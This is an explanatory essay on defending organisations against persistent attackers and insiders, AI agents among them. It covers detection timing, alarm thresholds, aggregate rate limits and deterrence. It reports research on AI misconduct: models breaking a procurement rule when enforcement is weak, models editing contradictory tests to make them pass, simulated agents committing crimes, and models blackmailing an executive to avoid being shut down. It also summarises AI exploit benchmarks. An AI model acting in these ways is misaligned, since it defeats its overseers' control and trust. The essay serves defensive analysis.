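*Being harder than the next target* only works against an attacker who would accept the next target. MalwareTech writes that once an organisation has closed the common routes, most attackers "simply give up and move on to the next target". This helps against ransomware gangs but not against an attacker with a fixed target, and an organisation that compares its security with its competitors' may not notice the difference.

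### Defences that hold better

A *hardware-bound credential* is a secret key stored in a chip. The chip can use the key to prove the holder's identity but never reveals it. The kind that Anthropic recommends for logging in also checks the website's address, so it won't work on a fake login page. The owner has no code to read out to a persuasive caller, no matter how many times the caller tries. An outsider has to steal the device or take over a computer on which the owner has already logged in.

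A hardware key doesn't stop an insider who is its rightful holder. It also doesn't stop an AI agent on a server that has its own hardware key, because the agent can use the key through the server without copying it. Hardware keys do stop an insider from logging in as a colleague with a password she saw him type, which is very valuable in an organisation that divides access carefully.

An *expiring token* is a string of characters that a login service issues and a program sends with every request until it expires. Many companies instead use permanent tokens and leave them in program code, where Anthropic expects an attacker with AI tools to look first. If tokens last an hour, one that an intruder finds in last month's files no longer works.

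Expiry is less useful against someone who steals a fresh token. A *bearer token* works for whoever presents it. *Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Sets the Right Test*, another commentary on the May guide, argues that Anthropic accepts bearer tokens as a baseline even though they fail its own test. How much this matters depends on the attacker's speed. MalwareTech cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike that put the average time criminal intruders took in 2025 to get from their first foothold to another machine or to greater privileges at 29 minutes, and the fastest at 27 seconds. At those speeds, a token that lasts an hour gives a thief plenty of time to use it, so a sensitive system should also tie each token to a hardware key, which makes a copy useless on any other machine.

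Token expiry doesn't stop an insider who still has access, because she gets a new token whenever the old one runs out. It helps once she leaves, or once the operator withdraws an agent's access, because any remaining tokens then stop working without anyone having to find them. In 1883, Kerckhoffs thought armies could not count on changing their keys through the upheavals of a long campaign. Computers can change keys every hour, so this defence holds much better today than it would have then.

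An *absent network path* is the hardest defence to defeat. If nothing connects the payroll computer to the office network, nobody can reach it from there, however often they try. Usually, though, the two are physically connected and only a setting blocks the connection, which somebody has the authority to change.

Anthropic recommends that each service accept connections only from the programs it needs to work with, and that it check their identity itself. An intruder who took over the machine that builds a company's software then could not use it to query the company's customer database. The same rule restrains an AI agent authorised to work on the build machine, unless the agent is also asked to manage the rules.

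*Access never granted* is the most useful of the ten against an insider, because it reduces the access she starts with. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the main complication of shared computers is that the "intruder" may be a legitimate user. They recommended giving each person and program only the privileges needed for the job, and refusing access by default. They argued that this default makes mistakes easier to notice, because a person mistakenly denied access soon complains, while access that an administrator forgot to forbid may go unnoticed for years.

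Confirming that someone lacks access to a file requires checking indirect routes as well as the file's access list. Saltzer and Schroeder asked whether a user called O'Hara could get at file X in any way. To answer that, one has to check whether O'Hara can open the file, whether he can change who may open it, whether he can change who may change that, and so on. An AI agent that can't read the payroll but can edit the program that assigns permissions can give itself access to the payroll.

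Restricting access is a limited defence because people need access to do their work. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, advice for heads of security, describes an agent that drifts from its owner's intentions as "indistinguishable from an insider attack" and recommends granting the narrowest capability that still completes the task. But an agent that repairs a company's main database needs enough access to ruin it, so the job needs other safeguards, such as approval by a second person.

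### Closing one route

Each of these defences covers only some of the ways to reach a target. If the archive employee can't get her file by the easiest route, she will try the next easiest.

Suppose an insider wants a file that she can copy from a shared folder in one hour, get from a colleague in three, or find on paper in twenty. Removing the file from the folder closes that route completely, but the time she needs rises only from one hour to three. A weaker defence that made copying from the folder take four hours would have the same effect, because she would still go to the colleague. If the company also stops the colleague from sending the file, she needs twenty hours. She gives up only when every remaining route would take more time than the file is worth to her.

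Closing an attacker's easiest route generally adds the difference in effort between that route and the next easiest. Even a perfect barrier can therefore contribute very little if another route is almost as easy. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that concentrating on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat may create false confidence in the system as a whole.

AI researchers call a version of this problem the *nearest unblocked strategy*. An article of that name on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, describes a developer who notices that an AI prefers some bad action X and penalises it. The AI may then choose X′, the action most similar to X that doesn't trigger the penalty. The developer has blocked one way of getting the unwanted result, but the AI otherwise ranks its options as before.

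A reader's comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes an early example, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which produced strategies for a naval wargame. Several times, a rule change blocked one of its strategies and the program found a similar one that was still allowed. The organisers could keep changing the rules, but each change addressed only the previous fleet.

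The post discusses whether an AI could learn the general restriction from enough particular examples, and so avoid things nobody had thought to forbid. The answer is uncertain, partly because the AI might instead learn to manipulate the person giving the examples. Access to files and machines is simpler to restrict, because an administrator can list what an agent may do and refuse everything else, which also blocks routes she never thought of. Saltzer and Schroeder's default of refusal works much better than a growing list of prohibitions, but the agent may still find a neighbouring strategy that makes harmful use of the permissions on the list.

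The analogy is limited because Arbital's argument concerns how an AI chooses between actions, and not every model that is blocked on one route will look for another. But a reviewer who assumes an attacker with a fixed target also assumes that the attacker will look for other routes, so the list of routes matters as much as the strength of any one defence.

### When a hard barrier becomes friction

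A barrier holds only while attacking it is difficult, and attacks can become easier. The two clearest recent examples involve the skill needed to exploit software flaws and the mathematics behind encryption.

Web browsers routinely run code written by strangers. To limit the damage from flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs this code, its developers isolated the memory that holds a web page's objects in a *sandbox*. Turning a flaw into an attack that escapes the sandbox used to take rare expertise, so most attackers could not do it.

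*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ExploitBench, a test that uses 41 V8 flaws that developers have since fixed. A model receives a vulnerable version along with the fix, and has up to 300 turns to write an attack. All the models could trigger the flaws, but only Anthropic's Mythos Preview could reliably get out of the sandbox. Over several trials, it gained full control of the program with 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so with the same tools, although one did so with two flaws using proprietary tools.

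A second test, ExploitGym, covers 898 flaws that have since been fixed in V8, the Linux kernel and many other programs. Within two hours per task, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 using the flaw the testers had given it, compared with 15 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also captured the target in another 69 tasks another way, such as through a different flaw. The testers did not count these as successes, but repairing only the listed flaw would probably not have stopped them.

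These results apply directly to anyone who installs fixes late. An attacker can learn from a published fix where the flaw was. Organisations could often wait a few weeks to install it, because turning this knowledge into a working attack took an expert's time. Anthropic now advises installing fixes on internet-facing systems within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available. The results don't show that the model could break into any up-to-date browser, because the developers had already fixed the flaws, the models received a great deal of information about them, and some standard protections were switched off in the ExploitGym comparison.

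In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models of this ability to become widely available within six to twelve months. Schneier, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, thought this had partly happened already, noting that AISI had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, to be comparable. On either view, defences that rely on skilled attackers being scarce have become less reliable. Removing a network path still works, because even a skilled attacker can't use a path that doesn't exist.

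Encryption is the usual example of a hard barrier because it relies on mathematics instead of scarce labour. Guessing a long key would take longer than any attacker has, but for most ciphers nobody has proved that there is no faster attack.

Researchers have begun to find shortcuts with AI. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. It also described an improved attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

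A more serious announcement followed on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards for resisting quantum computers. Both companies still brought forward their own move to those standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

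It is hard to judge from this how much the barrier has weakened. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reported the next day that neither the companies nor the US government had named the affected standards or explained whether the discovery breaks them completely or only weakens some of the assumptions behind them. The difference could determine whether an attack is practical. If an attack needs 2¹²⁸ steps, a shortcut that makes it a million times faster still leaves about 2¹⁰⁸, too many for anyone to carry out. If a shortcut reduced it to 2⁵⁰ steps, a small company could carry it out.

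The time we can expect encryption to hold has certainly changed. A patient attacker can copy encrypted files now and keep them until it becomes practical to read them. This matters a great deal for a list of informants, as it did for Kerckhoffs's besieged town, but not for a message that will be out of date by the evening. Reviewers should therefore record how long each secret has to stay secret and what makes it hard to decrypt. An insider with the decryption key can read the files without waiting for a mathematical discovery.

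### Has AI changed as much as the companies claim?

MalwareTech argues that attacks were automatic long before language models. In 1988, the Morris worm, a program that spread by itself, infected about a tenth of the internet in a day. In 2003, the number of machines infected by another worm, SQL Slammer, doubled every 8.5 seconds. The time intruders need to move through a network has fallen steadily since 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released. MalwareTech has spent over a decade studying criminal operations from the inside, and reports that most criminals still don't use generative AI. They buy ready-made services, which are cheaper and work better.

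MalwareTech also points out that Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's 32-step attack in seven of ten attempts, although nobody was defending the network. MalwareTech estimates that each success cost about $8,000 to $42,000, and that a criminal could hire several people for that.

This is a strong argument about criminals in 2026, and it usefully counters vendors who sell AI products as the only answer to AI attacks. It is weaker about other attackers. A state that will spend $10 million on an operation can afford $42,000 for a success, and may prefer a model to several people who could leak the plan. The test also measured a model from early 2026. A 30% success rate is low for a product, but it is alarming here because earlier models did not have this capability at all.

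Schneier suspects that Anthropic withheld Mythos because it was too expensive to offer widely, then presented the decision as responsible. He notes that the company Aisle reproduced the published results with smaller, cheaper models. Still, he considers the capability real, and expects a more dangerous period before defenders gain the advantage. Mozilla, for example, used Mythos to find 271 flaws in Firefox, and attackers can't exploit those flaws in updated copies. But many other systems can't receive a fix or never will.

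Another critic, Rosenquist, objects to the remedies, arguing in *Anthropic AI Security Framework is a Start but Fails to Deliver* that Anthropic's guide contains nothing new and isn't realistic as a practical framework. The first point is largely true, since Saltzer and Schroeder recommended minimal privileges and denying access by default half a century ago, but the age of the advice doesn't count against it. Whether organisations can follow it matters more, and Anthropic itself expects a full zero-trust programme to take several years.

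The sceptics and Anthropic mostly agree on which defences to install. MalwareTech recommends keeping login secrets where an intruder can't read them, giving every machine a different administrator password, blocking connections between machines that don't need them, and granting people only the privileges they need. Because each of these measures removes a route instead of lengthening it, they work however fast the attacker moves, which is why MalwareTech prefers them, and however patient the attacker is, which is why Anthropic does.

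The dispute therefore matters most to organisations that rely on friction against criminals and want to know how long they can keep doing so. If MalwareTech is right, they may have several more years. An organisation worried about the archive employee has no such grace period, because she has had a key since her first day and could always come back the next morning.

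## When delay still helps: detection and response in time

The unlabelled boxes may keep the archive employee busy until a guard arrives, even though they won't make her give up. Against an attacker who never loses interest, friction is mainly useful for this kind of delay.

### Schwartau's condition

The American security writer Winn Schwartau applied the idea of buying time for a response to computer networks. Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, offered formulas for practitioners, and in a later article Schwartau gives the central one:

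P > D + R

P is how long the protection holds once an attack begins, D is how long it takes to detect the attack, and R is how long it then takes to stop it. If P > D + R, the defender stops the attack in time, even though the attacker could eventually have got through.

In Schwartau's example, thieves smash a jewellery shop's window instantly with a hammer, so the protection time, P, is zero. The alarm goes off within a second and the police take about two minutes to arrive, which gives the thieves 121 seconds inside. Schwartau calls this the *exposure time*, and the owner has to ask how much the thieves can steal in it. For a network that detects an attack in 10 seconds, he allows two minutes to alert somebody, five for that person to get to a screen and two to fix the problem, which gives the intruder 9 minutes and 10 seconds.

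Schwartau sets P to zero for networks because nobody can measure how long software will resist an attack. Testers can measure this for safes by timing attacks on them. According to the DoD Lock Program's *Introduction to GSA approved Security Containers*, a Class 5 safe, which the US government approves for classified documents, resists forced entry for 10 minutes, covert entry for 30 minutes and surreptitious entry, which leaves no trace, for 20 hours. Commercial safes have similar ratings. Safe and Vault Store's *Burglary Ratings* explains that a TL-15 label means the safe resisted common tools for 15 minutes of working time.

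A safe therefore needs someone to come and check on it. American rules for Top Secret documents, published in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, require an approved safe and either an inspection by a cleared employee every two hours or an alarm that brings responders within 15 minutes. Inspections every two hours leave a wide margin against a break-in that takes 20 hours. Brute force is harder to stop, because the safe lasts 10 minutes and the responders may take 15. Other doors would have to delay the intruder for at least five more minutes after the alarm goes off. Otherwise the owner loses the documents, though the damage to the safe shows that they are gone.

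### Why delay before the alarm counts for nothing

Schwartau's condition can also be written as P − D > R, where P − D is the delay that remains after someone detects the attack. Suppose the owner of a building adds a fence that takes an hour to cut through but has no alarm. The fence adds an hour to P, but P − D stays the same because nobody notices the intruder until he reaches the building, which adds an hour to D as well.

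*Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* (Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor, 2007), written at Sandia National Laboratories, makes the same point about power stations. Delay before detection is "of no value" because it gives the guards no extra time. The manual counts an alarm as a detection only after someone has checked it and judged it real.

In their method, the analyst draws an *adversary sequence diagram*, which shows every layer between the outside world and the target and every way through each layer, and then works out the delay and the chance of detection along each path. In their example, a saboteur must get through a fence, an outer door, a wall and an inner door to destroy a pump. Suppose these take him 1, 3, 6 and 4 minutes, destroying the pump takes 5, and the guards need 12 to reach him.

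After cutting the fence, the adversary still has 18 minutes of work to do. He has 15 minutes left once he is through the outer door, and only 9 once he is through the wall, when an alarm would be too late. An alarm at the outer door is just early enough, and Whitehead and colleagues call this last useful moment the *critical detection point*. If the fence has a 50% chance of detecting him and the outer door 80%, the chance of a timely alarm is 1 − 0.5 × 0.2, or 90%. Even a near-perfect sensor on the inner door would not raise that chance.

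An extra hour at the fence would add nothing either. But five more minutes at the inner door would leave him with 14 minutes of work after the wall, so anyone who heard him breaking through it could raise the alarm in time. This is why a US military design handbook, *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, recommends putting critical assets deep inside a building, with as many barriers as possible between them and the intruder.

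### A 30-minute barrier

Suppose a barrier takes 30 minutes to get through, a guard notices the attack after 10 minutes, and help needs another 15. Help arrives after 25 minutes, five minutes before the attacker would get through.

Five minutes is a thin margin because real times vary. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) describes a Sandia method for estimating the chance that responders arrive in time. If the 20 minutes of remaining delay and the 15 minutes of response time are both normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 30% of its mean, responders arrive in time in about 75% of attacks. Raising this to 95% would require cutting the average response time to about nine minutes.

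If the attacker worked ten times faster, the barrier would last three minutes and he would finish before the guard noticed anything. An instant alarm would not help, because the responders would still be 12 minutes late. Doubling the barrier's strength would add only three minutes. The responders would have to arrive much faster, or the defender would need a kind of delay that the attacker's speed doesn't shorten.

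A barrier's rating therefore depends on the attacker. *The Role of Barriers in a Physical Protection System* (Madsen, Sandia, 1978) reported that determined, well-equipped attackers could get through traditional barriers surprisingly quickly. Designers often respond by assuming worst-case times for a highly capable attacker. According to *Development of a statistically based access delay timeline methodology*, also from Sandia, these times are often unrealistic and lead to very expensive systems. That criticism is fair when the attacker is a burglar, but the worst case may be the right one to plan for when the adversary is persistent.

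The barrier also fails if the attacker is an insider with a key. She gets through in seconds, and no alarm goes off because she is allowed to be there. P is close to zero and D has no limit, so it makes no difference whether the barrier would have delayed a stranger for 30 minutes or 60. In the Sandia diagrams, an insider can start at any point along the path.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020) acknowledges that analysing an attack as a path or timeline may not work for insiders, because they can spread their actions over a long period and carry them out in an unpredictable order. For computer systems, where insiders may already have the credentials they need, it recommends relying more on prevention, detection and response than on delay.

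Delay can still work against an insider if somebody is watching. The IAEA considers locks and restraints close to nuclear material effective when the area is under continuous surveillance. Obstacles may also force the insider to bring in tools or go beyond her normal duties, which gives her colleagues more to notice. In the archive, four hundred unlabelled boxes on open shelves only waste the employee's time. If she had to request each box at a desk, she would leave a record of up to four hundred requests, and somebody might ask about them.

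An insider can also choose a moment when the response is slow. Early on 17 February 2014, the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight hijacked the plane and flew it to Geneva. He told ground control himself, but the Swiss Air Force worked office hours, and the plane landed at 6:02 without a Swiss escort. A reviewer should therefore use the response time for a Sunday night rather than a weekday afternoon.

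### One large theft or many small ones

The IAEA distinguishes two ways of stealing nuclear material. In *abrupt theft*, an insider takes the target, or a significant quantity of material, in a single act. In *protracted theft*, the insider repeatedly takes small quantities, from one place or several. The insider may remove each quantity from the site straight away, or hide it on site and take everything out at once.

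Defences against abrupt theft are designed to detect one large event, such as a big discrepancy in the stock or a heavy load at the gate. A protracted theft doesn't need such an event, and each step can be too small for the instruments to distinguish from ordinary error. The stolen material may also come from a lower category, with weaker protection, and add up to an amount that would have belonged in a higher one.

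For protracted theft, the deadline in Schwartau's condition is the day the thief has collected enough. The IAEA says the defender must detect her before then to respond effectively. Suppose she needs 100 units and can take one a week. That would take her almost two years, which gives the defender plenty of time, but only if somebody adds up the losses. An alarm that checks each week separately does not do this.

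Protracted theft also has drawbacks for the thief. She has to repeat the same action many times, which raises the chance of detection, in line with the detection-rate formula. The IAEA tells evaluators to allow for this. She also has to get past periodic stocktaking and conceal what she has collected.

Stocktaking can detect the theft of physical material because the stolen items are missing. A copied file stays in its folder, so even a nightly count of files would not reveal the theft. An organisation has to record the copying itself and keep those records for as long as a patient thief might take to complete the theft.

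### The cost of a more sensitive alarm

Lowering the alarm threshold to catch small thefts produces more false alarms, often far more. Take a company with 1,000 employees that raises an alarm when anyone copies more than a set number of files in a day, and suppose each alarm takes 20 minutes to investigate. The table uses invented but plausible figures for how often innocent staff exceed each threshold. Its last column gives the time an insider would need to copy 10,000 files without exceeding the threshold.

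| Threshold, files a day | Innocent staff above it each day | False alarms a day | Investigation a day | Insider's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 2 minutes | 20 days |
| 200 | 1% | 10 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 50 days |
| 100 | 10% | 100 | 33 hours | 100 days |

If the company lowers the threshold from 500 to 100, a patient insider would still get every file, but it would take five times as long. The company would also have a thousand times as many false alarms and need more than four full-time investigators to check them.

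The alarm would catch a careless thief if somebody took it seriously. An employee who exceeds the 100-file threshold every day because she is stealing sets off only one alarm in every 101. The company has much the same problem as Herley's fraudster, who had to find a few viable victims in a large population. Investigators who have found nothing a hundred times may stop looking carefully, and if they wrongly dismiss an alarm, it doesn't count as a detection under Sandia's definition.

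One remedy is to combine two different sensors and raise an alarm only when both react within a short time. Whitehead and colleagues give a formula for the rate of *nuisance alarms*, which have a harmless cause such as an animal. If the two sensors produce N₁ and N₂ of these an hour, independently and at random, the combination produces

(T/60) × N₁ × N₂

an hour, where T is the time window in minutes. Two sensors that each react to something harmless every two hours would produce 24 nuisance alarms a day between them. With a one-minute window, the combination produces one every ten days.

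However, the system now misses an intruder who sets off only one sensor. If each sensor independently detects 90% of intruders, the pair detects 81%. The system also works badly against an intruder who spreads her actions out. To connect something she did in the morning with something she did in the evening, the window would have to be most of a day, and in that time both sensors would almost certainly react to something harmless anyway.

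Adding up small signals over time works better. Suppose an employee normally copies 60 files a day, with a standard deviation of 30, and begins to take 20 extra. On any one day, the extra files are within her normal variation. After 36 working days she has taken 720 extra files, while the standard deviation of her total has grown only to 30 × √36, or 180. Her total is therefore four standard deviations above normal. If copying followed a normal distribution, a check at that level would flag about one innocent person in 30,000, or roughly one a month in a company that checked all 1,000 employees daily. Real behaviour has more extremes, so the company should expect more false alarms than that.

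This helps a great deal against an impatient insider, but much less against a patient one. If she takes only five extra files a day, her total doesn't reach four standard deviations until day 576, when she has taken 2,880 files. Going more slowly therefore lets her take more before anyone notices. If she needs only 1,000, she can expect to finish in 200 working days without raising an alarm. A system that keeps updating its baseline from her recent behaviour would do even worse, because the baseline would gradually come to include the theft.

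### How long intruders go unnoticed

Investigators' figures suggest that detection usually takes days or months. *M-Trends 2026* reports that in the cases Google's security company Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median intruder spent 14 days in a network before anyone noticed, up from 11 the year before (Kutscher, 2026). Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise to intruders who stay on network-edge devices, which often lack monitoring.

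The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. The figure for IT workers is probably the most useful for judging a malicious insider, since they have real jobs and real access.

Such long intrusions also outlast many logs. Kutscher mentions that organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days, while some intruders have stayed for nearly 400. The median for the espionage cases was 122 days, so at least half of them began before the oldest entry in a 90-day log. A defender who notices the intruder may therefore be unable to find out how she got in or what she took.

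Other studies give different numbers, mostly because they measure different things. DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026) puts the average time to contain an insider incident at 67 days in 2025, down from 86 in 2023. DTEX sells insider-risk monitoring and sponsored the research, which covered 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations, according to the Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026). Ponemon's *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) explains that these incidents include careless mistakes and attacks by outsiders with stolen credentials. The 67-day average is therefore little guide to how long a deliberate, careful insider goes unnoticed.

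ASIS International's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that data breaches in IBM's 2026 study took a mean of 247 days to identify and contain. A few very long cases can raise a mean a lot, which may explain part of the gap with Mandiant's median. None of these studies can include undetected insiders, so the true times are probably longer.

Attackers, meanwhile, have become faster. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to another group. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, mainly because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Kutscher advises companies to treat even routine malware alerts as urgent. This makes sense if a minor infection can become a major one within half a minute, but companies that follow the advice will also have to investigate many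 more false alarms urgently.

### An insider at machine speed

The 22 seconds come from criminals who prepared their tools in advance, and Kutscher does not attribute the breaches of 2025 directly to AI. An AI agent that already has access could leave defenders much less time. The archive employee needs 80 weeks to search 400 boxes. If somebody reviews the access records every month and has a 10% chance of noticing her each time, she has an 85% chance of being caught over about 18 reviews. An agent that searches 400 digital folders at one a second finishes in under seven minutes. Even at one a minute, it needs less than seven hours, so it would almost certainly finish before the next monthly review.

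Some kinds of delay remain more effective than others after this change. The DoD Lock Program's *Security Filing Cabinets* gives the ratings of government safes in man-minutes and man-hours, which measure labour, so a faster worker or several working together can shorten the delay. A time lock set to open at nine in the morning keeps people out until then, however many of them there are.

A rate limit also forces an agent to take more time, so it regains some value when someone is monitoring the system. Suppose an agent wants 10,000 files and the system releases no more than 100 an hour. The agent needs 100 hours, and a daily review that recognises the problem can stop it after 2,400 files at most. If the company reviews the records only once a week, the agent may finish first. The limit also works only if the agent cannot change it.

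The limit has to cover all copies of the model together. A hundred copies with a limit of 100 files an hour each could take all 10,000 in an hour. The same applies to alarm thresholds. If 1,000 copies take ten files each, no single copy exceeds even the strictest threshold in the table. The IAEA's definition of protracted theft allows for several locations but still assumes repetition over time. Many copies could each take a small amount at the same moment, so the company has to add up what all the copies take together as well as what each one takes over time.

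Defenders can respond at machine speed too, because a program can pause an agent within seconds of an alarm, without waiting for a guard to arrive. Wrongly pausing an agent also does much less harm than wrongly suspending an employee. Ten false alarms a day that each stop an agent for ten minutes would waste less than two hours, so a company can use more sensitive alarms for agents than for staff.

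To protect secrets, the delay has to come before a file leaves the company, because a later pause does not bring it back. If an automatic check takes two minutes to find a problem and block the transfer, holding every outgoing file for five minutes satisfies Schwartau's condition for any problem the check can detect.

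## What restrains an insider other than difficulty

The archive employee could take her file on any evening when she stayed late. Most people in her position never would, because they could lose their job, go to prison or lose the respect of people they know. They may also like their employer or worry that a colleague will walk in. Organisations rely heavily on these restraints but seldom list them among their defences. A reviewer should list them, because several have little effect on a state's agent, and most work differently on an AI model, if they work at all.

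### The expected penalty

The earlier condition for making another attempt, pV > c, sets the chance of success times its value against the cost of trying. The prospect of punishment adds a further cost:

pV > c + qF

Here q is the chance that the attempt leads to punishment, and F is how much the punishment would harm her. Their product, qF, is the *expected penalty*. The economist Gary Becker formalised this reasoning in 1968. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) summarises his account as saying that rational people comply when the expected penalty exceeds the expected benefit of a violation.

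Suppose the employee could sell the file for $50,000, is certain to succeed, and values her career and liberty at $1 million. A 5% chance of losing them would cancel the expected gain. The lunch breaks she spends searching the boxes might be worth a few thousand dollars to her, so the risk of punishment restrains her far more than the tedium does.

In this formula, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling its severity. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026), citing the criminologist Daniel Nagin's 2013 work, reports that research on real offenders has found that certainty matters more. One plausible reason is that someone who expects to get away with a crime doesn't much care whether the sentence is five years or ten. If so, an employer who rarely checks on employees can't make up for it by writing harsher penalties into their contracts.

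The certainty of punishment is often low. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) cites figures from New South Wales, where legal action starts within 90 days for about 30% of non-domestic assaults and 21% of thefts from a person. Theft is probably harder to prove when an insider copies a file, because the original is still there.

A small penalty can even increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. Okamoto and colleagues describe a study of daycare centres that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents then came late, because they treated the fine as a price.

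### What remains for a state's agent

The table shows what is left of five common restraints. The entries are judgements about typical cases.

| Restraint | Ordinary employee | State's agent | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dismissal** | Loses income and perhaps a career | Loses a job that was partly a cover | Loses access, but has no income or career |
| **Prosecution** | Heavy, if the employer finds out | Heavy for a recruited insider, slight for an officer who can leave the country | None |
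| **Reputation** | Matters to friends and future employers | May improve in the eyes of the state | Mostly belongs to the developer |
| **Loyalty** | Often strong, but can turn into a grievance | Belongs to someone else, or is for sale | Depends on training and instructions |
| **Colleagues** | May notice, object or report | The same, unless the state recruits them too | Often copies of the same model |

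A state can raise an agent's gain and lower her penalty. It can pay her, look after her family, or try to exchange her for a prisoner if she is caught. The official who orders the operation doesn't risk prison himself. If a secret is worth $10 million to a state, and there is an even chance of losing an agent who would cost $500,000 to replace, the state's expected loss is only $250,000.

The threat of prosecution mainly deters the person a state wants to recruit, and mainly before she agrees. After her first theft she already faces prison, so each further theft adds less to her possible punishment, and the state can threaten to expose her if she stops. An employer can weaken this trap by making it safe for staff to report a recruitment attempt early, even if they have already done something foolish.

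Long-running cases show that a severe penalty may achieve little when discovery is unlikely. Pistillo and colleagues note that some human insiders hid their activities for decades. If the chance of discovery is 5% a year, a spy has a 36% chance of lasting 20 years. The restraints are therefore weakest on the insiders Martin and Mercer consider potentially the most harmful, those recruited and directed by a capable outside group.

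### Threatening an AI model

A model's operator can retrain it, restrict it or shut it down, but several experiments from 2026 suggest that the prospect of a penalty is an unreliable deterrent.

Okamoto and colleagues had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required the company to buy from suppliers with an environmental certificate, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. The researchers made each request 25 times. When the rule was a plain command with no mention of a fine, ten models complied every time. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, equal to the saving, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4, while five models still complied every time. With a large fine and a likely audit, Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100%.

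Gemini's results look much like what Becker's reasoning would predict, with the daycare effect added. But the company would have paid the fine, so the experiment shows how models weigh costs to their employer, not whether a penalty on the models themselves would deter them. Even so, the results are a practical warning that a line in the instructions about weak enforcement, which somebody might add for completeness, can lead a model to treat a rule as optional.

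Visible enforcement helped some models. When the rule was stated neutrally and the fine was small, news that another company had paid a fine raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92%. But under the same conditions, an urgent deadline cut every model's compliance to 9% or less.

Ozer and Nti tested whether threats to the model itself affect how often it cheats. They gave five models 20 small programming tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the specification, so no honest solution could pass them all. They told the models to follow the specification and leave the test file alone. Two Claude models never cheated in 240 runs. The other three models cheated in 68% of runs without pressure and in 67% when threatened with shutdown.

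The threat was meant to pressure the models to succeed, not to punish cheating, so this is an indirect test. But if the models avoided shutdown as people avoid dismissal, the threat should have had some effect. Repeated failure and criticism, by contrast, raised the rate to 86%.

Ozer and Nti also told some models that a human auditor would review every change to a file. This tests the certainty of being caught more than the severity of the punishment. GPT-5.6's rate of cheating fell from 97% to 75%, but the notice made little difference to DeepSeek or Qwen. Of two models added later, Kimi K3 cheated in 57 of 60 runs without the notice and 26 of 60 with it, while Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in every run. The overall effect in the planned analysis was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. An audit notice takes almost no effort to add and may be worth including, but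 nobody should count on it for a model they haven't tested.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues went further and imposed penalties. They put ten agents, all running on a Grok model, in a simulated town where they could work, vote, steal, intimidate and start fires. In one set of runs, agents could report crimes to the police, and a proven report led to a sanction. One agent, Anchor, had instructions to "manufacture productive conflict" and committed 90% of the crimes in that study.

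Across five runs of each kind, the agents other than Anchor committed 39 crimes without enforcement, 18 when reports sometimes led to a sanction, and 9 when a signed record could prove every report. Anchor committed more crimes with enforcement than without it. In a later study, where agents could report from anywhere, Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and the median gap between a sanction and its next crime was one hour of game time. Agents who reported crimes also became targets.

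Few victims reported anything in the first of these studies, the runs varied a great deal, and all the agents used one model. Anchor's instructions also make it a poor guide to how often a model would behave this way, though a fairly good example of a persistent adversary. As with the immobilisers, the penalty seems to have restrained the agents with little reason to offend but not the one with a fixed aim.

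When the system instead refused every criminal action before it took effect, Anchor kept trying, but no crime succeeded. Hyland-Wood and colleagues had an interest in this result because they designed the blocking system, but the result is unsurprising, since the software left the agent no way to commit a crime.

In another test, the organisation that kept the records cheated. Its central server upheld none of 42 complaints against its own agents and all 55 of its false accusations against others. The equivalent in a company is an insider who can edit the logs. The chance of punishment, q, may then be close to zero for her and higher for an innocent colleague.

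Reputation is also hard to use as a restraint on a model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that agents enter a market with "no reputation to lose" and no colleague who remembers them. Their developers have both reputations and income to lose. A contract that makes a developer pay for damage puts the expected penalty on a party that can respond to it, though only by building a better model or better controls.

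### Loyalty that comes from training

Loyalty restrains people even when nobody is watching. A model's nearest equivalent comes from its training and instructions, and in 2025 it looked fragile. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* describes a study of 16 major models. The researchers gave each model a harmless business goal and control of an email account at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and that the same executive planned to shut the model down at five o'clock that day. Models from several developers tried to blackmail him.

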